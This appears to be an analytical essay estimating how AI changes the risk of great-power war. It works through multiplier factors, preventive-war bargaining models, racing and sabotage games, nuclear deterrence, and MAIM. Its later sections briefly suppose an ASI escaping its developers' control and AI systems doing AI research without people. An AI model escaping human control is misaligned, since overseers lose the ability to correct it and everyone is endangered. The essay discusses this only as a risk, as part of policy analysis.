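Clare's baseline covers war between any two great powers. He has four countries in mind, the United States, China, Russia and India, which make six possible pairs. Using the whole baseline to estimate the risk of war between the United States and China would therefore include the risk of other wars, such as a border war between China and India.

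One way to find the right share is to compare forecasts for different pairs. 80,000 Hours reports that in June 2023, Metaculus forecasts put the chance of war at 17% for the United States and China by 2035, 19% for China and India by 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia by 2050. These convert to yearly rates of about 1.6%, 1.8% and 0.8%, so the United States and China account for 38% of the three pairs' combined yearly rate.

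A survey of 50 experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century suggests a smaller American–Chinese share, 23%. This comes from its median forecasts of conflict in the next 20 years, which were 10% for the United States and China, 12.5% for China and India, and 20% for NATO and Russia. 80,000 Hours distrusts the survey because the Project didn't identify the experts or define exactly what counted as a conflict.

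Taking 38% of Clare's annual rate of 0.55% gives a rate of 0.21% a year for the United States and China, or a 2.1% chance of war in ten years. An AI factor of 1.5 raises the ten-year chance to 3.1%, and a factor of 3 raises it to 6.1%. Using the experts' share instead of 38% lowers the ten-year baseline to about 1.2%.

But the Metaculus forecasts put the risk for this one pair at 1.6% a year, about three times Clare's baseline for all pairs combined. Unlike an average over five centuries, they reflect current tension over Taiwan. They also include whatever effect the forecasters already expected from AI, so multiplying them by an AI factor could count that effect twice.

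The AI factor also has to match the pair of countries it is applied to. If AI triples the risk of war between the United States and China but doesn't change the risk for other pairs, the combined rate rises by a factor of only about 1.75. Applying that combined factor to the United States and China, the two countries most involved in AI, would badly understate how much AI raises their risk of war.

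### Where a factor could come from

The easiest way to choose the factor is by direct judgement. Clare's durable-peace hypothesis, for example, cuts the rate by 80%, which means applying a factor of 0.2 for nuclear weapons, trade and everything else that has changed since 1945. He assumed this number rather than measured it. If the combined effect of nuclear weapons and the postwar order is still a matter of judgement after almost eighty years, we should not expect to know AI's factor precisely.

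An AI factor can be compared with an effect size from research on trade. Bruce Russett and John Oneal reported that raising two countries' economic interdependence from the 10th to the 90th percentile reduced the risk of a fatal dispute between them by 32%. That is a factor of 0.68, so reversing the change would give a factor of about 1.5. Anyone who proposes an AI factor of 1.5 is therefore claiming that AI raises risk about as much as undoing a very large increase in trade would.

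This comparison helps us judge whether a factor is large or small, but it doesn't measure AI's actual effect. A fatal dispute is usually much smaller than a war. Countries that trade heavily also tend to be richer and to belong to the same institutions, so the effect of trade is hard to isolate, and Clare suspects that the study overstates it. Trade also varied across many countries and decades, so researchers could compare pairs of countries that traded more with pairs that traded less, but there is no similar record for advanced AI.

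Power transitions are a closer analogy, because AI might let one great power overtake another. In *Destined for War*, Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 (75%) ended in war. To turn that rate into a multiplier, we need to know how long the transitions lasted and how often similar rivals fought when neither was overtaking the other.

If each of Allison's transitions lasted 30 years (an invented figure), a 75% chance of war would mean a hazard rate of about 4.5% a year. Dividing that by the historical 2% for all great powers gives a factor of 2.3, and dividing it by the 0.21% calculated above for the United States and China gives more than 20. Neither factor is right, because the first compares the rate for one pair with the rate for all pairs, and the second compares old rivalries with a baseline already adjusted for the peace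 since 1945.

Most other studies find a smaller effect than Allison's, according to 80,000 Hours, and the result depends on how researchers define a transition. Most of Allison's cases predate nuclear weapons. America and China were already in something like a power transition before modern AI, so a factor for AI should include only the additional shift in power that AI causes.

Arms races look like the most obvious analogy. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reviews research on them, including a 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl. That study found that arms races are most dangerous between countries that are already rivals, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. The United States and China are already rivals.

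Rivals may also build more weapons because they expect to fight, in which case the arms race is partly a symptom of the danger. The competition over AI may also not be an arms race in this sense. Kempkey and colleagues cite Paul Scharre's argument that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon one can count, and that military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks a real arms race. Scharre made that argument in 2021, so the spending claim needs checking against current budgets, but his distinction between AI and countable weapons such as battleships still holds.

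The evidence suggests that a single factor may not work for nuclear-armed pairs. The political scientist Greg Cashman writes that most researchers think nuclear weapons greatly reduce the chance of war between two countries that have them. India and Pakistan still fought a small war in 1999, and the weapons don't seem to prevent lesser crises. If AI also affects crises and wars differently, it might make crises more common while making leaders more careful once one starts, or the reverse. We would then need one factor for crises and another for escalation, and would multiply the baseline by their product.

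### What a survey would have to ask

Forecasters could supply a factor if someone asked the right questions. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues came fairly close to asking them in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), when they questioned a team of Metaculus's best forecasters about several risks involving the United States and China. The median forecasts were a 20% chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028, a 15% chance that China would, and a 19% chance that an air or sea incident between the two countries' forces would cause military casualties before 2028.

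The survey had no question about whether the first two events would change the chance of the third. Calculating a factor requires the chance of an incident if AI enters nuclear command and the chance if it does not. If forecasters had answered 25% and 17.5%, the average, weighted by the 20% chance that America adopts AI, would match the 19% they actually gave. The ratio of hazard rates would then be about 1.5.

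Those answers could still mix up cause and effect, just as forecasts for a world where AI stops can. A country that expects a war may rush to put AI into its command systems, so incidents would be more common in futures with AI even if AI caused none of them.

Another problem is that the 20% covers only adoption that becomes public by 2038. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States would adopt the technology, but only a 35% chance that this would become public if it happened, which multiplies to 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 10%. A factor based on publicly known adoption would leave many secret adoptions in the group without AI, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

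### Published estimates

No published estimate of great-power war risk appears to apply an explicit AI factor. 80,000 Hours names AI as a major risk factor but gives no number for it. Three other sources come closer to applying one.

Kempkey and colleagues use an explicit multiplier, but it measures how smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, affect the risk of great-power war as AI advances, rather than the overall effect of AI. One of their models multiplies the rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by an "instability effect", where 1.0 means that smaller conflicts make no difference. They think this effect will probably rise, but they don't say by how much. They warn that "likely" expresses confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so an analyst who turned "likely" into a large factor would be misusing their work.

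*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adjusts the risk of war numerically for AI in order to estimate whether war will delay AGI. It tentatively estimates a 30% chance that China attacks Taiwan and a 10% chance of global war. It then raises the chance of severe war by 2042 to 40% if the world is on course for transformative AGI, because progress in AI would give states more incentive to fight and could upset the balance of power. It calls the 40% a "subjective judgment call".

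The factor implied by these numbers depends on how much the two kinds of war overlap. If every global war began with an attack on Taiwan, the starting risk would be 30%, and a rise to 40% would mean multiplying the hazard rate by about 1.4. If the two never overlapped, the starting risk would already be 40% and the factor would be 1. The essay says that they may overlap substantially, which suggests a factor closer to 1.4. But much of this risk is of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which would become a great-power war only if the United States or another great power joined in.

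Metaculus users have also forecast the chance of a world war after AGI. Their forecast for *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* was 10% with 36 forecasters. It had fallen to 8% with 60 forecasters when it was listed as a related question beside *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). Their forecast for *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* is 22%, or about 5% for a typical five-year period. Going from 5% to 8% would mean a factor of roughly 1.7.

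That figure deserves little weight, partly because different people answered the two questions. Read literally, the first would include a world war that broke out before AGI, which would make the years after AGI look more dangerous than forecasters think they are. The error could also go the other way, because the 22% already reflects AI; the forecasters list "AGI/ASI coming soon" among the factors that raise it.

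### What a single factor leaves out

The method's main advantage is that anyone can check it. It has only two inputs, so a reader who thinks AI doubles the risk rather than triples it can redo the calculation immediately. Starting from past wars also makes it harder for vivid scenarios to inflate an estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of great-power war in the next decade would have to explain why AI multiplies Clare's baseline rate by more than twelve.

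But the factor alone doesn't show why an analyst chose it. Two analysts might both choose 1.5, one because she expects preventive war and the other because he expects accidents, and they would need different evidence to change their minds. They would also disagree about what to do, since a treaty that slowed the race to AGI might greatly reduce her factor but hardly change his.

A single factor also hides differences in how AI affects each cause of war. It is an average of those effects, weighted by how much each cause contributes to the baseline rate. In an invented example, commitment problems account for 40% of the baseline rate, private information for 20%, accidents for 10% and everything else for 30%. If AI triples the rate of war from commitment problems, cuts the rate from private information by a fifth, doubles the rate from accidents and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall factor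 is 1.86. For a pair of countries where commitment problems account for only 10% of the baseline and everything else for 60%, with the other two shares unchanged, the same effects give a factor of 1.26. A factor estimated for one pair of countries, or from one century's wars, may therefore be wrong for another even if AI affects each cause in the same way.

Multiplying several factors can also count one trend twice. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the spread of AI capabilities appears in more than one of their pathways, so treating the pathways as independent could double-count it. If an analyst assigns 1.3 to arms racing and 1.3 to the spread of military AI, the product is 1.69, but if both factors describe the same thing, the combined factor should be 1.3.

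A multiplier can't represent a route to war that contributed nothing to the baseline. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts, but none became a direct war between the superpowers. Taken literally, that record gives this route a rate of zero, which no factor can raise. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the record reflects successful management of a serious danger, helped by well-established communication channels and hours to decide. AI could weaken those protections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that the superpowers developed procedures to manage nuclear risk, but states have none for AI more advanced than people. It also warns that an adversary's AI could create new threats to command and control.

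If AI creates new routes to war, their risk should be added to the baseline instead of included in the multiplier. Suppose the new routes add 0.1% a year, an invented figure. That raises a baseline of 0.21% by almost half but a baseline of 2% by only a twentieth. The yearly rate is then the old baseline times the AI factor, plus the rate for the new routes. The rate for the new routes can't be estimated from history, so the analyst has to work out how such a war would start.

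### When the factor matters more than the baseline

The table below shows the chance of war between any two great powers within ten years, using four baselines and four factors. The third baseline is Clare's later forecast for 80,000 Hours, which gives a 30% chance that a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year will occur before 2050. Like the Metaculus forecasts, it probably already includes some effect of AI.

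| Baseline | Yearly rate | Factor 0.8 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare in 2022: 35% by 2100 | 0.55% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Clare's two hypotheses: 45% by 2100 | 0.77% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| 80,000 Hours: 30% by 2050 | 1.3% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| Constant risk | 2% | 14.9% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 46.1% |

The two inputs affect the total risk of war about equally here. Without AI, moving from the lowest baseline to the highest multiplies the ten-year chance of war by 3.4. On the lowest baseline, moving from the smallest AI factor to the largest multiplies it by 3.6. In general, the input with the larger ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values matters more. For someone who is sure that AI's factor lies between 1.2 and 2, that is the baseline, but for someone who thinks the factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10,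 it is the factor.

The amount of risk AI adds depends more on the factor than on the baseline. When the risks are small, AI's contribution is roughly the baseline probability × (factor − 1). Raising the baseline by 10% therefore raises AI's contribution by 10%, while raising the factor by 10%, from 1.5 to 1.65, raises it by 30%, because the part above 1 grows from 0.5 to 0.65. This effect is stronger when the factor is closer to 1. Moving the factor from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles AI's contribution, and moving it from 1.1 to 0.9 turns the added risk into a reduction of the same size, whereas changing the baseline can't turn an added risk into a reduction.

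## When would a shift in power caused by AI make attack seem worthwhile?

Bargaining theory gives an explicit condition for preventive war, whereas a multiplier based on past wars can't show why a government would start one over AI. A declining state attacks when it expects to lose more by waiting than the sum of what its rival can offer it today and what it would lose by fighting. A state is declining if it is losing power relative to its rival, even if it is growing quickly.

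### The condition for preventive war

The model below is a two-stage simplification of the one in Fearon's 1995 article. Two states are in dispute, and both know that power will soon shift from one to the other. It needs five symbols:

- V is the value, to the declining state, of everything in dispute, both now and in the future. The examples set it at 100.
- s is the fraction of V that comes before power shifts.
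- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war fought now.
- q is its chance of winning a war fought after the shift.
- w is what a war would cost it, in the same units as V.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect pV − w, because the model assumes that whoever wins keeps the whole prize for good. If it waits, the most its rival can offer before the shift is everything, or sV. After the shift it gets only a share that matches its reduced strength, (1 − s)qV. So it attacks if

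pV − w > sV + (1 − s)qV,

which rearranges to

(1 − s)(p − q)V > s(1 − p)V + w.

The left side is the declining state's loss from waiting, which is the fall in its strength times the value of the years in which it will be weaker. On the right, s(1 − p)V is the most the rising state can concede today beyond what the declining state would get anyway from its present strength.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, a fifth of which comes before the shift in power. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 20% chance later, and a conventional war would reduce its payoff by 10. All numbers in this model are invented. Attacking now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining state. The best peace it can get is worth 20 + 16 = 36, which is everything before the shift plus 20% of the remaining 80. It therefore attacks even though its rival has offered all it can give today.

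Now suppose that both states have nuclear weapons. The declining state would lose 500 from nuclear retaliation, five times the value of everything in dispute, and it thinks the chance of retaliation is 10%. That adds 50 to its expected loss from war, so attacking no longer makes sense.

| Case | Loss from waiting | Most the rival can concede | Cost of war | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fast shift; conventional war | 32 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
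| Same shift; 10% risk of nuclear retaliation | 32 | 8 | 60 | No |
| Slower shift (s = 0.5); conventional war | 20 | 20 | 10 | No |
| Smaller shift (q = 0.5); conventional war | 8 | 8 | 10 | No |

With the large, fast shift, the declining state attacks only if its expected losses from war are below 24. If conventional fighting accounts for 10 of that, the chance of nuclear retaliation must be below 2.8% for an attack to be worthwhile, so even a leader who is 95% sure that the other side won't retaliate with nuclear weapons should hold back.

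In the third case, the shift comes later, so the rising state has more time to compensate its rival, and the rival has fewer years of disadvantage to fear.

### What happens in later bargaining

The model so far assumes that the rising state will later take only the share its strength justifies. It might take more by exploiting the weakened declining state's fear of another war. In the conventional example, the declining state could expect 16 from a war after the shift, minus the cost of 10, so the rising state has to offer it only 6. Peace is then worth 26 to the declining state instead of 36.

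Under this harsher assumption, the declining state attacks at any war cost below 40, up from 24. The highest chance of nuclear retaliation it would accept rises from 2.8% to 6%. A high war cost deters attack less than one might expect, because a state that fears war today will also fear it later, when its rival can take advantage of that fear.

Fearon's original model makes the harsher assumption and has no final year. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is how much it values next year relative to this one. If δ is 0.95, the formula multiplies the cost of war by only 0.0025. The formula stops applying once war is so costly that the declining state would rather give up everything than fight, which could well be true of nuclear war.

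The rising state might instead promise the declining state a larger share of the later value. If it could bind itself to leave 38% instead of 20%, the declining state would get 50.4 from peace and 50 from war, while the rising state would get 49.6 from peace and less than 40 from war. Both would do better with peace, but the commitment problem prevents the rising state from binding itself.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could make such a promise believable. It models a country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition can stop the country from getting its way. The country may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The country first signals restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack.

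A public promise doesn't help the rival tell the two types apart, because an aggressive country would make the same promise, wait until it had its advantage, and break it. In the paper's basic model, the promise works only if the penalty for breaking it would exceed what an aggressive country would gain from dominance. That condition is hard to meet, partly because rapid growth driven by AI could make a penalty that looks huge today seem trivial later. Leaders also change, so a rival that trusts the current president may not trust the next one.

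Patell and Guest suggest penalties that take effect automatically. The Iran nuclear deal is a partial precedent, since United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that stay locked until their owner has been attacked, although both sides would have reason to trick the lock.

But the rival doesn't have to believe the promise completely. In their model, the rival compares the harm from war with the harm from losing its sovereignty, multiplied by the chance of losing it. If war would be 60% as bad as losing its sovereignty, the rival attacks only if it thinks that chance is above 60%. A promise that lowered its estimate from 70% to 50% would be enough to prevent an attack.

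### RAND's analysis of preventive attack

According to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI using four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

In the model above, p, q and s describe the nature of the shift, and w is the cost. The other two variables need additions to the model. A strike on data centres might fail, or delay the rival by only a year. If it has a chance e of preventing the shift, its expected benefit is e times the loss from waiting. In the main example, a strike with a 50% chance of preventing the shift has an expected benefit of 16. The rival can still concede 8, so the strike is worthwhile only if it costs less than the remaining 8. If nuclear retaliation would cost 500 and there were no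 other costs, the chance of retaliation would have to be below 1.6%.

The variable for inevitable conflict covers both a future war and excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger. If leaders see only a one-in-four chance that the rival would abuse its strength, the expected loss from waiting falls from 32 to 8, which the rival's concessions today could fully offset. This is one reason the same technology might provoke a war between enemies but not between allies.

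Burdette and Demelash think attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to come quickly and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders have more reason to think they can catch up. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios for preventive action and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

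They also find that, in their model, a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, even though the state that is behind may appear to have more to fear.

A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act before anyone knows what AGI can do. Suppose it would lose 32 if its rival's AGI proved decisive, but it thinks there is only a 40% chance of that, and a strike has a 50% chance of working. The expected benefit of striking is 6.4 (32 × 0.4 × 0.5). This is less than the 8 its rival could concede, so a strike isn't worthwhile even if it would cause the state no losses.

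A state that already has AGI can see how powerful the technology is, and may be able to use it to make an attack more effective. Suppose the state's chance of winning a war is 80% and would fall to 50% if its rival caught up, with s still at 0.2. It would lose 24 by waiting. If a strike has an 80% chance of working, its expected benefit is 19.2. The rival can concede at most 4, so the strike is worthwhile at any cost below 15.2. The leader stands to lose less than the laggard, but it is surer of the loss and better able to prevent it.

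This argument holds only if the monopoly is visible and useful in war. A leader that expects to stay ahead anyway gains little by attacking, and a rival with a secure nuclear force can still raise the losses from war far above 15.2. If the finding is right, though, an analyst who covers only the years before AGI will miss some of the most dangerous years.

The wording of the finding changed between versions. The working paper compared preventive wars, while *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares preventive attacks. An attack may be a single strike after which the other side chooses not to retaliate, so the chance of attack should be higher than the chance of great-power war. The word "low" is also imprecise, since one analyst could use it for 1% and another for 8%.

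Other researchers disagree about the absolute risk. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme of opinion about the risk of preventive conflict, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. Hendrycks's group proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the idea that rivals will sabotage any attempt to gain sole possession of superintelligence.

The model also covers many of the ways states could prevent an attack. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three: making attacks look unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards for restraint. Threatening retaliation works less well against sabotage or a cyberattack that nobody can trace. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AGI development across many hardened data centres, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting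 Stability*, also want AI infrastructure to be more resilient. In the main example, if dispersal cut a strike's chance of success from 50% to 25%, its expected benefit would fall to 8. The rival could match that with concessions, so a strike would gain nothing even if it had no downside for the attacker.

### Games of racing, sabotage and striking first

The preventive-war model assumes a race for AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask why two countries would race. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, from dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, and instability that leads to conflict.

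If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating when its rival is cautious therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

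As an invented example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3, so that the benefit of accelerating is 12.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 5 | Payoffs if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for the faster, 53 for the slower | 62 for the faster, 38 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

When c is 5, both countries accelerate and end up with 65 instead of 70. When c is 20, the game becomes a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Each country will stay cautious if it expects the other to, and accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate.

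Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. The countries can then sustain caution more easily if AGI probably won't arrive in the next round, because each can threaten to race in all later rounds if the other cheats. That threat works only if both benefit more in the meantime from mutual caution than from racing, and if each can detect cheating. It is a much weaker deterrent if AGI seems close, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out.

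The countries in this game cannot attack. War enters only as part of c, so the game can't produce a probability of war, and an analyst would have to estimate that risk separately before choosing c. The game does help show when racing and preventive motives are likely to occur together. A large gap between A and B makes countries more eager to race and gives the one that expects to lose a stronger reason to strike.

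Root's first game is also a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but it includes hostile acts. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet both sides choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can support caution.

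A small game with invented payoffs shows how allowing strikes can change the result. Suppose each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Without strikes, sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 5.

If each side can also strike first, an attacker gets 6 when the other side doesn't strike, and the victim gets −10. If both strike, each gets −5. Under mutual sabotage, either side can raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by striking, and a side that expects to be struck also does better by striking. The only equilibrium is now mutual attack, which is far worse for both sides than mutual sabotage.

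Nuclear retaliation might reduce the attacker's payoff from 6 to 3. Mutual sabotage is then stable again, because neither side wants to strike a rival that isn't about to attack. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium. A side that is certain of being struck gets −5 if it attacks too and −10 if it doesn't, so fear of an attack could be enough to start a war.

Finally, Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks could make it worthwhile for the countries to cooperate against proliferation, much as a large shared loss makes mutual caution stable in the racing game.

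### Would AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Some writers think that a country that alone possessed artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds people in every strategically important domain, would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent weapons no one else could match, or find a way to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could respond. No alliance or treaty could then restrain that country. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack while it still could.

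In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that such an advantage would require either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear weapons, and he expects AGI to provide neither. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 separate nuclear weapons. If the chances are independent, it has only a 5% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, there is still about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives.

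The chances might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the command system could disable many weapons at once. This seems the best objection to the arithmetic. Fearon answers that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its victim recovered.

Missile defence has a different weakness, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A country that feared its missiles would no longer get through could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or hide weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon accepts that an AGI that could control people's minds might defeat all these measures, but considers the idea fanciful.

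Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate how little economic size counts against nuclear weapons. It has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population but is quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

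This doesn't rule out war. The risk is higher over something both sides care about intensely, such as Taiwan, and AGI could help a country seize less vital territory. Fearon also thinks a first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear during a crisis than from a plan made in peacetime. His argument implies that q in the model stays fairly high when a nuclear state's survival is at stake but could fall when lesser interests are.

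*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives more weight to rapid change. It cites a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, and warns that ASI could emerge quickly enough to give one state a decisive advantage. But it also cites Fearon's doubts and the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If a declining state can steal its rival's technology within a year, it would be at a disadvantage for at most that year, so it loses less by waiting.

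Unlike the standard model, the paper considers the danger that the winner of the race might lose control of its own ASI. If both governments believed this could happen, they would have a shared reason to slow down, but if only one did, it might attack a rival's AI project even if it didn't fear the rival's intentions, and no promise of restraint would reassure it.

The dispute over deterrence changes the estimate only under certain conditions. In the earlier example, the declining state has a 60% chance of winning now, and s is 0.2. Suppose that a decisive advantage for its rival would reduce q to zero (a loss of 48), while an ordinary lead would reduce q to 0.5 (a loss of 8). Someone who puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 60% gets an expected loss of 32, and someone who puts it at 10% gets 12.

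In a conventional war, the declining state needs an expected loss above 18 to attack, so its decision depends on which view of AGI its leaders hold. With the 10% risk of nuclear retaliation, it needs a loss above 68, and attack isn't justified on either view. If leaders also regard domination by their rival as a disaster in its own right, and count it as a loss of 200 on top of the lost prize, the expected losses become 152 and 32. Only the first is above 68, so the decision again depends on their view of AGI.

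Two people can disagree completely about AGI and still give similar estimates of the risk of war, if both think leaders would accept almost any settlement to avoid nuclear war. They need to determine how a government would compare foreign domination with the loss of its cities. There is little evidence on this, because no nuclear power has had to choose between them.

### Strikes on data centres

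American policy analysts have begun to discuss preventive strikes openly. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power because of AGI. It does not assume that AGI would automatically bring dominance, and it recommends an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI.

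Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific programme, has gone further, writing that Washington should in some circumstances consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has finished building it. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*, he told an online event that agencies including the Department of Defense should start assessing what intelligence would justify such actions. He accepts that planners would have to consider the risk of a general war.

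The think tank proposed preparing an option, which is different from recommending its use, and its proposal is weak evidence of what a president would do, so it should raise an estimate only slightly. The proposal does fit Burdette and Demelash's finding that attack may come from the state that is ahead, if the United States is still ahead at the time.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that a state will attack data centres once it is already fighting, but they are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war to destroy them. Neither host country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China could if its data centres were attacked.

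A strike could also fail to stop the project. China might have copied the trained model elsewhere, or have other data centres that American intelligence had missed. The United States would then have suffered the losses that come with attacking and given China a stronger reason to use AGI against it. In the model, that lowers e and raises the chance that the rival will abuse its strength later.

### From a condition to a probability

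The model gives a yes or no for each set of inputs. To get a probability, an analyst has to assign chances to different input values, because nobody knows how leaders will assess the loss from waiting or the cost of war. Using a single best guess for each input can be very misleading.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a 70% chance that leaders will see a loss of 10 from waiting, a 20% chance that they will see a loss of 30, and a 10% chance that they will see a loss of 150. The obstacle to attack, meaning the rival's possible concessions plus the cost of war, has a 10% chance of being 20, a 40% chance of being 70, and a 50% chance of being 200. The average loss is 28 and the average obstacle is 130, so an analyst who used only the averages would conclude that attack was never worthwhile.

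But the loss exceeds the obstacle in some combinations. If the two are independent, the chance that attack looks worthwhile is 7%. Five of those seven percentage points come from the one-in-ten case in which leaders see a loss of 150, so finding out how likely that case is would help much more than refining the estimate of the typical case.

The two inputs may not be independent. Leaders who fear their rival most might also be surest that it would retaliate. If everyone who saw a loss of 150 also faced an obstacle of 200, the chance would fall to about 2%. If they all faced an obstacle of 70, perhaps because they thought the rival would be easier to attack now than later, it would rise to about 12%. Even with the same separate estimates of losses and obstacles, the answer can vary more than fivefold depending on how the analyst thinks fear of a rival's AI relates to fear of its nuclear weapons.

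## How is an AI-driven preventive war broken into conditional steps?

For a preventive war over AI to happen, one state would have to try to build a dominant AI, a rival would have to attack the project, and both would have to keep fighting until the war became large-scale. Chained conditional decomposition gives each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The bargaining condition for preventive war applies only to the second step, the decision to attack.

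### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most detailed public example is about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival build ASI alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly corrupting its training runs, then by open cyberattack, and finally by bombing data centres or power plants.

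The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches its nuclear weapons because the other could still retaliate. MAIM relies instead on striking before the rival's project is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

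The proposal includes a prediction that rivals will threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises. It also includes a recommendation that governments make these threats safer by discussing red lines, escalating gradually and letting each other verify what they are building. An estimate of the risk of war depends mainly on the prediction.

### Delaney's three premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, restates the prediction as three premises and gives each a probability. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur.

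1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (about 70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives about 25%.

For China, losing nearly all its power means that the Communist Party is out of office or the country is no longer a great power. China might expect such a loss because AI could take over AI research and quickly turn a small American lead into a huge one. An American ASI that escaped control would be no better for China. Delaney also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely. But like Fearon, he doubts that even ASI could disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Spying on a project also doesn't reveal what the finished AI will do, and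 many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to ASI.

The case for the second premise is mostly that China has reason to distrust the United States. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its interests, so if China expected to be at its mercy, China would take great risks to prevent that. To earn China's trust, the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create an AI without this rule, but Delaney thinks it may be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

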